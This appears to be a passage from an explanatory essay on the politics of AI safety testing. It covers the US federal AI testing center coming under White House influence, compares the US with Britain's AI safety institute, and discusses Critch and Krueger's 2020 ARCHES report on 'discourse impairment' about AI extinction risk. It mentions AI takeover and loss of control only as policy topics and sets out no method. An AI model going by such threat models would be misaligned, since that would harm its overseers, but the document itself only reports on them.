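According to two former officials, the center's staff now also report informally to a White House office. In April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the two men.

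Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a tiny office will get more attention, and perhaps more money, if it is closer to the president. Both could be right. A tester that the White House listens to is useful when the White House wants the truth, as it seems to have done after Mythos, but much less useful when the president has already announced the answer. Publishing the findings would help outsiders tell which of these was happening.

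The labels don't explain the center's troubles well. Its directors left and its reports stopped before Trump wrote about a hoax, and its $10 million budget would have been small under any name. The labels may matter more to future policy. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force, and Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, expected that it would have to reconcile the divided factions in his Cabinet. He has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks, who popularized the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", took a role on that council when he stopped being AI czar.

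### Britain, where the labels are weaker

British newspapers write about doomers too, but neither of the parties that have governed since 2023 has built a policy on mocking them. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created the safety institute and hosted the 2023 summit. Labour kept the institute after winning power in 2024. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, although most of the leading companies are in the United States. It has continued to publish its findings, including a long report in December 2025 on trends in what advanced models can do. When American officials considered reviewing models before release in May 2026, one of their examples was a process that Britain was developing.

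Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, then spent 2025 putting off the bill. Ministers wanted investment from those companies and didn't want to move far ahead of Washington. Britain failed to pass a law even though it had avoided most of the name-calling, which is another reason to doubt that the labels stopped Congress from passing one.

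Comparing Britain with the United States suggests that labels harm evidence-gathering more than lawmaking. A British minister can fund research on losing control of AI without being accused of siding with the other party. But the two countries differ in many ways, and one comparison can't show which differences matter.

### A warning from 2020

The AI researchers Critch and Krueger foresaw some of this in 2020, before the public had taken much interest. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists ways AI might lead to human extinction and social conditions that would make it more likely. One condition is "discourse impairment", in which people and institutions fail to assess the danger together because they can't talk about it properly.

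They named four possible causes. Too many unreasonable alarms could make the whole subject seem inflammatory. Researchers might stop sharing information they considered too dangerous to spread. People might associate the subject with science fiction and refuse to take it seriously. The subject might also become politicized, so that a person's view of the danger followed from their ideology. They gave the example of climate change, on which Americans' beliefs closely track their party.

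Trump has since made the same comparison for the opposite purpose, by putting AI takeover and climate change on one list of hoaxes. His voters have only partly followed him. When Pew asked about climate change in 2022, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called it a major threat, a gap of 55 points. In YouGov's poll of late September 2026, the parties differed by 24 points on whether AI's risks were very serious. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but AI appears to be less than half as partisan as climate change. The bills that Republicans and Democrats have sponsored together also suggest that AI is less partisan. The gap could still widen, since a single poll can't show a trend.

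Critch and Krueger also suggested two signs of trouble to watch for. The first is a mismatch between public and expert opinion, which is hard to judge here because the experts disagree so much among themselves. The second is AI researchers not feeling comfortable saying honestly what they think. The companies look better on this second measure than one might expect. Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke under their own names, as did many of their colleagues, and Hubinger kept working at Anthropic afterwards.

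Two former officials who described the federal testing center's new arrangement to the Associated Press spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people who still work there. The 2020 report cites research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If federal testers began to do the same, outsiders would struggle to notice as long as the center keeps its results private.
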